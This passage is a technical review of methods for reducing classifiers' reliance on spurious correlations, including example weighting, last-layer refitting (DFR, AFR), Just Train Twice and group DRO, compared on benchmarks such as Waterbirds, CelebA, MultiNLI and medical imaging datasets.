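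To test the account on real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a trained network's last-layer features to four dimensions. Training a linear classifier on a balanced subsample instead of all the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. With only four features, the classifier could not memorize thousands of pictures, although the network that produced the features may already have done so. The leading feature on Waterbirds had long tails in each group, which is consistent with the theory. However, they did not compare subsampling with weighting, which might have worked as well with so few features.

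### Losses that keep the weights effective

Weights fade because the loss falls exponentially, so it's possible to preserve them by changing the loss. Zhai and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal that replaces the exponential tail with

1 / (m − (β − 1))^α for scores m of at least β,

where α and β are constants. For linear classifiers, the limit then depends on the weights.

In the square of four groups with α = 1, each score eventually grows like the cube root of the product of weight and training time. The ratio between the scores therefore stays fixed instead of approaching one, so the choice of weights matters however long training lasts. If 95% of the weight is on aligned examples, their score ends up 2.7 times as high as that of the conflicting examples, and θ₂/θ₁ settles at 0.45, compared with zero under equal weights.

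Other methods adjust the scores inside the loss so that small groups need larger margins. Subtracting a constant c from a score m has little lasting effect, because e^(−(m − c)) = e^c · e^(−m), which is the same as giving the example a weight of e^c. Multiplying the score by a constant has a lasting effect. If the loss is e^(−m/2) for conflicting examples and e^(−m) for aligned ones, the scores of the conflicting examples eventually grow twice as fast. In 2021, Kini and colleagues combined both adjustments in a single loss and also found that only the multiplication changes the limit.

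### Early stopping, regularization and short training

With the standard loss, weights work if training stops before their effect fades or if a penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data closely. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong L2 penalty (0.1 instead of 0.0001 on CelebA) greatly reduced the worst-group error of large weighted models, though it somewhat raised their average error. On CelebA the best weighted model was still a small one, but on Waterbirds larger models did better once the penalty was strong. Subsampled models did well at most penalty strengths, while models trained with neither weights nor subsampling did badly at all of them.

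A penalty without example weights can increase reliance on the spurious attribute. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show this for linear regression with an L2 penalty in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure reliance by replacing an example's core feature with that of an unrelated example, such as replacing a boat on blue water with a truck, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With no penalty and more examples than features, this covariance is zero on average. As the penalty grows, the covariance rises and then falls. Given enough data and uncorrelated core features, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in the range where the covariance is still rising.

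A two-feature calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. With unlimited data, the coefficients are as follows.

| Penalty | Core feature | Spurious feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The penalty is lower when two correlated features both have moderate coefficients than when one of them has a large coefficient. Under a very strong penalty the spurious coefficient shrinks again, but only because all the outputs shrink. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so its predictions depend on the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the other one, which keeps rising as the penalty gets stronger.

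Balancing weights reduce the correlation in the weighted data to zero, so the spurious coefficient is zero at every penalty strength. This may be why strong regularization reduced worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' weighted models but not in their models trained on all the data without weights.

Bombari and Mondelli also show that size can act like a penalty. They consider very wide two-layer networks whose first layer stays random, and prove that training the second layer without a penalty gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with one. In their experiment with 2,000 training examples, the implied penalty is about 0.05 with tanh, a common activation function, and the network relies on the spurious attribute. With an almost linear activation function, the implied penalty is about 0.005 and the reliance nearly disappears. Their analysis shows that leaving out the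 penalty does not by itself prevent a large network from relying on a spurious attribute, but it does not include example weights, so it does not explain why their effect fades.

With early stopping, the effect of example weights depends on how long the network trains. Byrd and Lipton trained a network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with weights that matched a change in class proportions at test time. The weights improved accuracy on the changed proportions early in training, but the benefit then wore off. Because the same weights can be effective at one epoch and nearly useless at a later one, anyone who tunes them has to tune the stopping time and the penalty with them. Average accuracy is a poor guide for this tuning, because in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues it was higher for the large models and weak penalties that did worst on the rare groups.

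The fading effect of example weights matters less for language models that train for only a few epochs. The final model in Just Train Twice trained for at most five epochs on MultiNLI and CivilComments, far fewer than the hundred or more that BERT needed before extreme weights stopped mattering. On Waterbirds it trained for up to 300 epochs, but with a much lower learning rate and a much stronger regularization penalty than in ordinary training, which both delay or prevent a perfect fit.

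Training error on the rare groups is a rough guide to whether larger weights will help. If a network already fits every rare example, they are unlikely to help much, and it makes more sense to stop training earlier, strengthen the penalty or subsample. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, the best weighted models still misclassified 12% to 18% of their worst group in training. A more direct test is to train two networks with different weights and compare their predictions on the rare groups in the validation set.

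## Reweighting only the last layer

Example weights lose their effect when a network can fit every example, but removing its reliance on a spurious attribute may not require retraining the whole network. A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. With two classes, one score is enough:

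score(x) = θ · φ(x) + b.

If the features describe both the bird and the background, the problem may be only in the coefficients θ. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on versions of Waterbirds. On each version, they used ERM to train ResNet-50, an image network already pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs). They then tested it on the usual pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

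| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On images without backgrounds, the networks trained on correlated data recognised birds almost as well as the others. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an image's score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, which gives the wrong answer. Shrinking the forest's contribution to −1 would raise the total to +1 and correct the answer without changing any feature.

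### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set, without weights or group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of a smaller set of examples that have group labels, normally the validation set.
3. Keep all examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
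4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to zero).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the coefficients.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set, choose the strength that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set. Despite its name, the method balances the groups by subsampling rather than by weighting examples, and the weights that change are those on the features. The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 pictures, so each fit uses 532 pictures to set 2,048 coefficients.

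The table gives worst-group accuracy. Two rows are for methods that refit the last layer on training data, and one of these uses a feature extractor trained without the minority groups (blond men in CelebA).

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR, validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| DFR, training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
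| DFR, training data, no minority groups in step 1 | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

With validation data, DFR comes within 1.5 points of group DRO or beats it on three datasets, and it needs no group labels for the training set. Its average accuracy is 0.7 to 4.9 points below ERM's. But DFR fits parameters to the validation set, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. When DFR uses only training data, group DRO does better on all four datasets, by 12 points on CivilComments.

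Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the weaker results with training data to memorization. The extractor has fitted the rare training examples, so their features differ from those of new examples from the same group, and a last layer fitted to those features works less well on new data. On CelebA, leaving the blond men out of the extractor's training and using them only to fit the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points. The same approach made no clear difference on Waterbirds.

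### Why the last layer is easier to correct

DFR partly avoids the problem of weights losing their effect during training, because it uses a balanced subsample instead of weights and because subsampling removes the spurious attribute's advantage in the max-margin argument. The extractor is also fixed, so it can't memorize the new examples.

The protection is incomplete because 2,048 coefficients are enough to fit 532 pictures exactly. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Refitting the last block of layers as well, on the same balanced data, did not help, with worst-group accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA.

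Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, show that a network can still contain the information needed for high worst-group accuracy after group weighting has lost its effect. They trained a whole network on Waterbirds with each group counting equally. At the end of training, its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, no better than ERM's 68.9%, although stopping early gave 77.4%. Refitting only the last layer of the fully trained network raised worst-group accuracy to 91.3%.

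### Whether the core feature is there

Izmailov and colleagues used the refit to measure how well a network represents the core feature. They trained networks by ERM and by group DRO with early stopping, then refitted the last layer of each on balanced validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy, before → after the refit | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% → 91.1% | 90.7% → 89.9% |
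| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% → 78.8% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

After the refit, the ERM networks came within two points of the best group DRO result on every dataset. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from its last layer. Stronger penalties on large parameters also tended to improve the last layer more than the features.

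#### Features from pretraining

The networks in these results may have learned the core feature during pretraining rather than from the correlated data. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources by refitting the last layer on three different extractors.

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
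| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Nearly all of the performance on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning.

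CelebA is better evidence that ERM learns the core feature. Without pretraining, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 85.0%. However, the correlation in CelebA is easier to overcome because gender alone can't identify blond people.

#### Stronger correlations

To test stronger correlations without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour. When 95% of the training digits had their class's usual colour, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When all of them did, refitting raised it from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

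A good result after the refit doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature, because features learned for one task can be useful for another. In a second experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and the object to classify in its bottom half. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the objects. Although the network had never trained on clothes before the refit, it distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. It reached only 61.4% for cars and trucks.

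Networks trained on the whole pictures represented cars and trucks well when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases. When it always matched, refitting the last layer worked about as well as it did with the control network, so training had added little or no information about the vehicles. The core feature can thus be missing from a network's representation when it is much harder to learn than a spurious attribute that always matches the label.

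Refitting the last layer also has a limited effect on which features a network relies on. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ImageNet network chose the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. Refitting the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

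#### When a group is missing

DFR also needs examples of every group. Izmailov and colleagues tried to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, where many of the sick patients already have a chest drain as treatment. The data include no healthy patients with a drain, so the team could not balance the groups and instead refitted the last layer on all the validation data. They measured the probability that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, separately for sick patients with and without a drain. The lower of the two figures rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

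### Using fewer group labels

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, developed a similar method at the same time as DFR. They train the whole network by ERM on one part of the training data, which needs no group labels, and then retrain only the last layer by group DRO on the rest. On Waterbirds, they used 30% of the training data for the last layer, which would include about 17 waterbirds on land.

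The two parts must not overlap, for the reason Kirichenko and colleagues give. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the minority groups were easier to separate among new pictures than among the training pictures. They report that the method is competitive with group DRO applied to the whole network while using only a fraction of the group labels. Limiting group DRO to one layer also makes it less likely to overfit small groups.

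#### Weights from the first model's loss

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) combines a last-layer refit with the idea behind Just Train Twice. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. They use the other 20% to refit the last layer, giving each example the weight

w_i ∝ exp(−γ · p_i) / n_y,

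where p_i is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label, n_y is the number of examples with that label in the 20%, and γ is a constant to tune. A penalty on the squared distance from the original coefficients keeps the new layer close to the old one.

With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets 52 times the weight of one with the same label and p = 0.95. The ratio can't exceed e^4.4 ≈ 81, whereas weights of 1/p have no upper limit. On Waterbirds, this value of γ gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

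Unlike in Just Train Twice, the first model can train until it fits all its data, because its errors on the other 20% still reveal the spurious correlation. On average, AFR took 6% longer than ERM, and Just Train Twice took 205% longer.

Unlike DFR, AFR relies on example weights, whose effect could fade. On CelebA, AFR fits 2,048 coefficients to about 32,600 pictures. Even when Qiu and colleagues gave all groups equal weight, the layer correctly classified only about 86% of the worst group in the data it was fitted to, so changing the weights could still shift errors between groups. On Waterbirds, the 20% used to fit the layer contains only about 960 pictures, fewer than the coefficients, so early stopping and the penalty matter more.

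| Worst-group accuracy | Just Train Twice | AFR | DFR (fits the last layer with group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | 52.3% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

AFR has a clear lead over Just Train Twice only on Waterbirds. On chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia and the spurious attribute is the source of the image, its lead is close in size to the variation between runs. Both methods improved greatly on ERM, which had a worst-group accuracy of 4.4% on that dataset.

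On CelebA, no value of γ balanced the groups. The first model has difficulty with blond women as well as blond men, and there are far more blond women. A blond man and a blond woman with the same p get the same weight, so raising the weight of one group also raises that of the other. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the labels, but it could not balance the groups either. This suggests that the predictions lack the information needed to do so, in which case Just Train Twice has the same limit.

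AFR needs group labels only for tuning, so it works better than DFR when there are few. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation labels, about five images, AFR kept nearly all of its gain over ERM, while DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups, so good tuning is unlikely to explain AFR's result. AFR still worked because its performance depends little on γ, and it did much better than ERM on Waterbirds at every value from 0 to 30. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

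### Very few conflicting examples

The standard validation sets contain enough conflicting examples to fit a last layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested DFR and four other methods without this advantage. The study used small synthetic and real image datasets with spurious attributes such as gender or a colour cast, and made the correlation extremely strong in both the training and validation data.

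DFR works less well when one group is very small, because the smallest group determines the size of the whole balanced set. If the Waterbirds validation set were as skewed as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, DFR would have 52 pictures, 13 from each of the four groups, to fit its 2,048 coefficients. Setting aside half of them to choose the penalty would leave six or seven waterbirds on land for measuring accuracy, so a single error would change that group's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that such shortages made tuning unreliable.

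For the methods that need group labels, they also tried labels from an automatic tool that clusters pictures by the regions that influenced the network's decision. The tool had difficulty with complex features and with very small groups, which are the cases where DFR most needs correct labels.

Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters each picture just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or a model already free of the bias, then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the alteration probably affected only a spurious attribute, and the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups, even empty ones, whereas DFR can only select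 from existing examples. However, the teacher gives the method information that DFR doesn't have.

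## On which datasets the methods help

Most of the figures so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the older methods, and they often copy the older methods' results from earlier papers. A fairer test gives every method the same data, the same number of tuning runs and the same rule for choosing the best run.

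### Seven methods with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues ran such a test on the four standard benchmarks. They compared ERM, Just Train Twice, group DRO and four ways of balancing the data, which weight or subsample either the classes or the groups. Their weighting changes how often training draws each example, so that batches contain the classes or groups in equal numbers on average. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and kept the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

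| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class weighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group weighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
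| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Just Train Twice beat ERM by 0.6 points on average, compared with 16.2 in the 2021 paper. It gained 6.5 points on CivilComments, lost 4.1 on CelebA and made no difference on the other two datasets. Class weighting did equally well on CivilComments, as one would expect if the error set there is nearly the same as the toxic class. Class weighting also has two fewer settings to tune and takes about half as long per epoch.

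MultiNLI shows roughly how much these scores vary by chance. Its three labels are almost equally common, so class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 pairs and class weighting changes almost nothing. ERM and the two class-balancing methods are therefore nearly the same procedure here, yet their scores range from 64.9% to 68.0%. A difference of three points on a single dataset may come from the random search alone.

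Idrissi and colleagues found in statistical tests that the methods that use no group labels in training perform similarly, except that class subsampling does worse on CivilComments. Class subsampling discards 87% of the non-toxic comments, and the researchers suspect that this leaves too few examples of the worst group. Just Train Twice also beats ERM on CivilComments by more than three times the standard deviation between runs, so the difference is probably real.

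They recommend trying group subsampling first if group labels are available. It took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. Without early stopping or strong penalties, its mean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while group weighting's fell by 12. This is consistent with the theory that deleting examples still works in a network that can fit all its data.

#### Why ordinary training did so well

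Just Train Twice scored about the same on Waterbirds in both studies, 85.6% and 86.7%, but the ERM baseline scored 85.5% in the first and only 72.6% in the second. The baseline differed even more on CelebA, at 79.7% and 47.2%. Both teams chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the selection rule does not explain these gaps.

Idrissi and colleagues do not explain it either, but their best settings suggest that a wide search matters. On Waterbirds, even their five best ERM settings ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while other teams' ERM networks reached only 60% to 75%. The best network there trained on batches of four pictures for about 257 epochs. Very small batches make the updates noisier, which may hinder memorization, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect. On CelebA, all five of the best settings used batches of 128 and a fairly strong penalty on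 large parameters.

The comparison may also underrate Just Train Twice. Its best configuration on Waterbirds had the highest learning rate and the weakest penalty in the search, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found best. An identification model trained this way could fit nearly the whole training set within 40 to 60 epochs and leave almost no misclassified examples to repeat, which would explain why the two scores differ by only 0.1 points. Both methods also had the same 50 tuning attempts, although Just Train Twice had six hyperparameters to tune and ERM had four.

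#### Why MultiNLI is different

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, because only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word and a network has to learn other features to classify the rest. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the training data.

Group weighting has a similar effect when training is short, and the best group-weighted model stopped after two epochs. If each epoch draws as many pairs as the training set contains, the model sees every pair in the smallest group about 45 times over those two epochs but misses more than a third of the pairs in the largest group. Group DRO adjusts the weights according to each group's loss, so it can correct a mild correlation without balancing the groups completely. This explanation is a conjecture,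 which the researchers illustrate with a single hand-picked sentence pair.

### Four kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* covers more ground, with 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Its framework splits the probability of a label y into three factors. With c for the core feature and a for the attribute,

p(y | x) = [p(c | y) / p(c)] · [p(a | y, c) / p(a | c)] · p(y).

The first factor stays the same wherever the model is used. The second depends on how the attribute is distributed, and the third on how common each label is. In Waterbirds, a land background divides the odds of "waterbird" by about 19, and the lower overall frequency of waterbirds divides them by another 3.3.

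Besides spurious correlation and class imbalance, the benchmark distinguishes attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, and attribute generalization, where some values never occur in training.

To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, the benchmark uses normalized mutual information,

2 · I(a; y) / (H(a) + H(y)),

where H is the uncertainty about a variable and I is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label. The measure is zero if the two are unrelated and one if each determines the other. From the training counts of Idrissi and colleagues, it is about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. By this standard only Waterbirds has a strong spurious correlation, and the benchmark classes MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance.

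The benchmark tries 16 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, then repeats the best one with three random seeds. In its main comparison, the methods get no group labels for the training or validation set. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, and the best settings are those with the highest worst-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set. DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) refits the last layer on balanced data.

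| Dataset | Kinds of shift present | ERM | Just Train Twice | Class weighting | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 71.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 48.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | spurious correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 57.9% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
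| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 60.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 65.1% | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
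| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | attribute and class imbalance, missing attributes | 35.0% | 30.6% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | missing attributes | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Living17 (unfamiliar subtypes) | missing attributes | 27.7% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| Mean | | 59.9% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |

The average gain of Just Train Twice is close to zero because it gains 19 points on CheXpert but loses 12 on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. CheXpert also accounts for about 70% of the average gain from class weighting. Large gains occur only on some of the datasets with a spurious correlation or class imbalance.

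DFR's result on Waterbirds is a special case. The method normally refits on the validation set, and in the Waterbirds validation set the backgrounds are already balanced within each kind of bird, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

A separate experiment in the benchmark balanced the data for only one part of the network. Balancing the last layer's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, while balancing the feature extractor's data made almost no difference. For attribute imbalance, balancing the feature extractor's data helped instead, but only by 1.1 points. When attributes were missing from training, both kinds of balancing lowered accuracy slightly, as one would expect from the overlap condition.

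### Choosing settings without group labels

Just Train Twice depends heavily on how one chooses its settings. Liu and colleagues compared choosing them by average accuracy on the validation set with choosing them by worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
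| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When their settings were chosen by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than an ERM network (72.6% and 47.2%) whose settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy tended to result in weaker penalties and longer training, the conditions in which example weights lose their effect.

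Idrissi and colleagues measured the same loss for all seven methods. The table gives the best mean worst-group accuracy for each combination of labels.

| | Group labels in validation | No group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels in training | 80.5% (group DRO) | 68.4% (group subsampling) |
| No group labels in training | 76.2% (class weighting) | 63.1% (class weighting) |

Removing the validation labels lowers scores by 12 or 13 points, and removing the training labels lowers them by 4 or 5. Just Train Twice drops from 74.1% to 54.4%, below the 57.9% that ERM reaches under the same conditions. The top right cell is somewhat artificial, because someone with group labels for the training data could set part of it aside for validation.

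#### How many labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also reduced the size of the validation set.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

Their table's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth to CelebA, but the numbers in the table show it on Waterbirds. The main text matches the numbers, describing performance as still high with 119 Waterbirds pictures (one tenth) and 993 CelebA pictures (one twentieth).

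One twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set contains about seven waterbirds on land, so one mistake changes the accuracy on that group by 14 points. Even these small sets have a larger share of rare examples than the training data.

Delzer and Bender used validation sets that were as skewed as their training sets. In most of their datasets, each rare group had 8 training examples and 2 validation examples, so validation accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that so few examples do not represent the variety within a group, a problem that worsens with each additional spurious attribute.

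#### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

*Change is Hard* offers a way to choose a model without group labels. It compared several rules for when to stop training, using six datasets. Stopping at the highest average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available. Stopping at the highest validation accuracy on the worst class reduced this gap to 1.8 points. The two rules differed most on CheXpert, where the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points.

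This rule suits datasets where the worst group belongs to a rare class, such as blond men in CelebA. It fails if the correlation is equally strong in every class and the validation set is as skewed as the training set. A classifier that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95% on the Waterbirds training data. The standard validation set would reveal this classifier's flaw, but only because the dataset's makers knew about the correlation with background and balanced the backgrounds within each class.

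#### What worst-group accuracy can miss

Whether a method helps also depends on the metric. *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

On CelebA, a classifier can have better worst-group accuracy and still be wrong more often when it labels a man blond. The ERM network of Liu and colleagues correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 99.3% of other men. Only 2% of the men in the training data are blond, so in data with the same proportions, about 58% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. A classifier that was right on 90% of every group would have a much better worst-group accuracy, but only 16% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. In medicine, the equivalent would be many false alarms.

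The definition of a group also matters. In their tests on texts from two sources, Tan and colleagues varied the link between source and label in the test data, from stronger than in training to reversed. Across five runs, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not predict worst-group accuracy on data where the link was reversed.

The groups are presumably whole sources, because this result would be surprising if each group had a single label. Changing how common a group is does not make its examples harder. But a source's accuracy is an average over its positive and negative texts, so it shifts with their proportions. The scores did change almost linearly with the strength of the link. Reporting accuracy for each combination of source and label would avoid the problem. On the reversed data, Just Train Twice averaged 0.58, barely more than ERM and well below balancing.

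### Medical images

Some of the clearest recent evidence for balancing when the attribute is known comes from medical data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They selected training images so that 95% followed a link between the diagnosis and the patient's sex, then balanced the four combinations of diagnosis and sex by repeating examples of the rare ones. They did the same for handwritten digits, with thick or thin strokes as the attribute, and for eye scans, with an artificial filter as the attribute.

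Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a positive example above a negative one. The correlation is reversed in the test sets below. The last column shows results with an added penalty that makes the features for the diagnosis statistically independent of the features for the attribute.

| AUROC on reversed data | ERM | Balancing | Balancing and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (0–4 or 5–9) | 88% | 97% | 98% |
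| Pleural effusion | 46% | 84% | 85% |
| Drusen (deposits in the eye) | 74% | 90% | 98% |

Balancing alone accounts for nearly all the improvement on the X-rays. It also raised AUROC from 79% to 88% on the original test set, so the gain did not depend on reversing the correlation. On the eye scans, results varied widely across the five training runs for ERM and balancing, with standard deviations of 15 and 9 points, but barely varied for the combined method.

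Balancing only partly removed information about the patient's sex from the features used for the diagnosis. A simple classifier could still predict sex from them with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Adding the penalty to balancing lowered the accuracy to 54%.

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation on the digits. Up to about 85%, no method improved much on ERM. At 95% most methods gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% balancing and several others gained 25 to 30. ERM did so badly at 98% that there was much more to gain.

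Evidence on Just Train Twice in medicine is more mixed. In *Change is Hard*, it improved on ERM on three of the four medical datasets, but class weighting beat it on all four. *SpurCon* (2026) classified medical images from precomputed features, with baselines including Just Train Twice, inverse-frequency weights and DFR. Its own method, which trains the features to bring related examples closer together, had higher worst-group accuracy than the earlier methods on all three datasets.

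### Large pretrained models

A network pretrained on a huge and varied image dataset may depend less on the spurious attribute from the start. *Change is Hard* found that larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested this with DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. They kept each model fixed and fitted only a new last layer, either on all the training data or, as in DFR, on data with groups of equal size.

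The datasets include two versions of Spawrious, a collection of artificial dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for eight animals, where they are worst-class accuracy.

| Dataset | 21 million parameters, ordinary → balanced | 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% → 90.4% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% → 74.9% | 77.7% → 89.9% |
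| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% → 49.9% | 52.4% → 73.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 56.0% → 54.5% | 76.8% → 74.2% |
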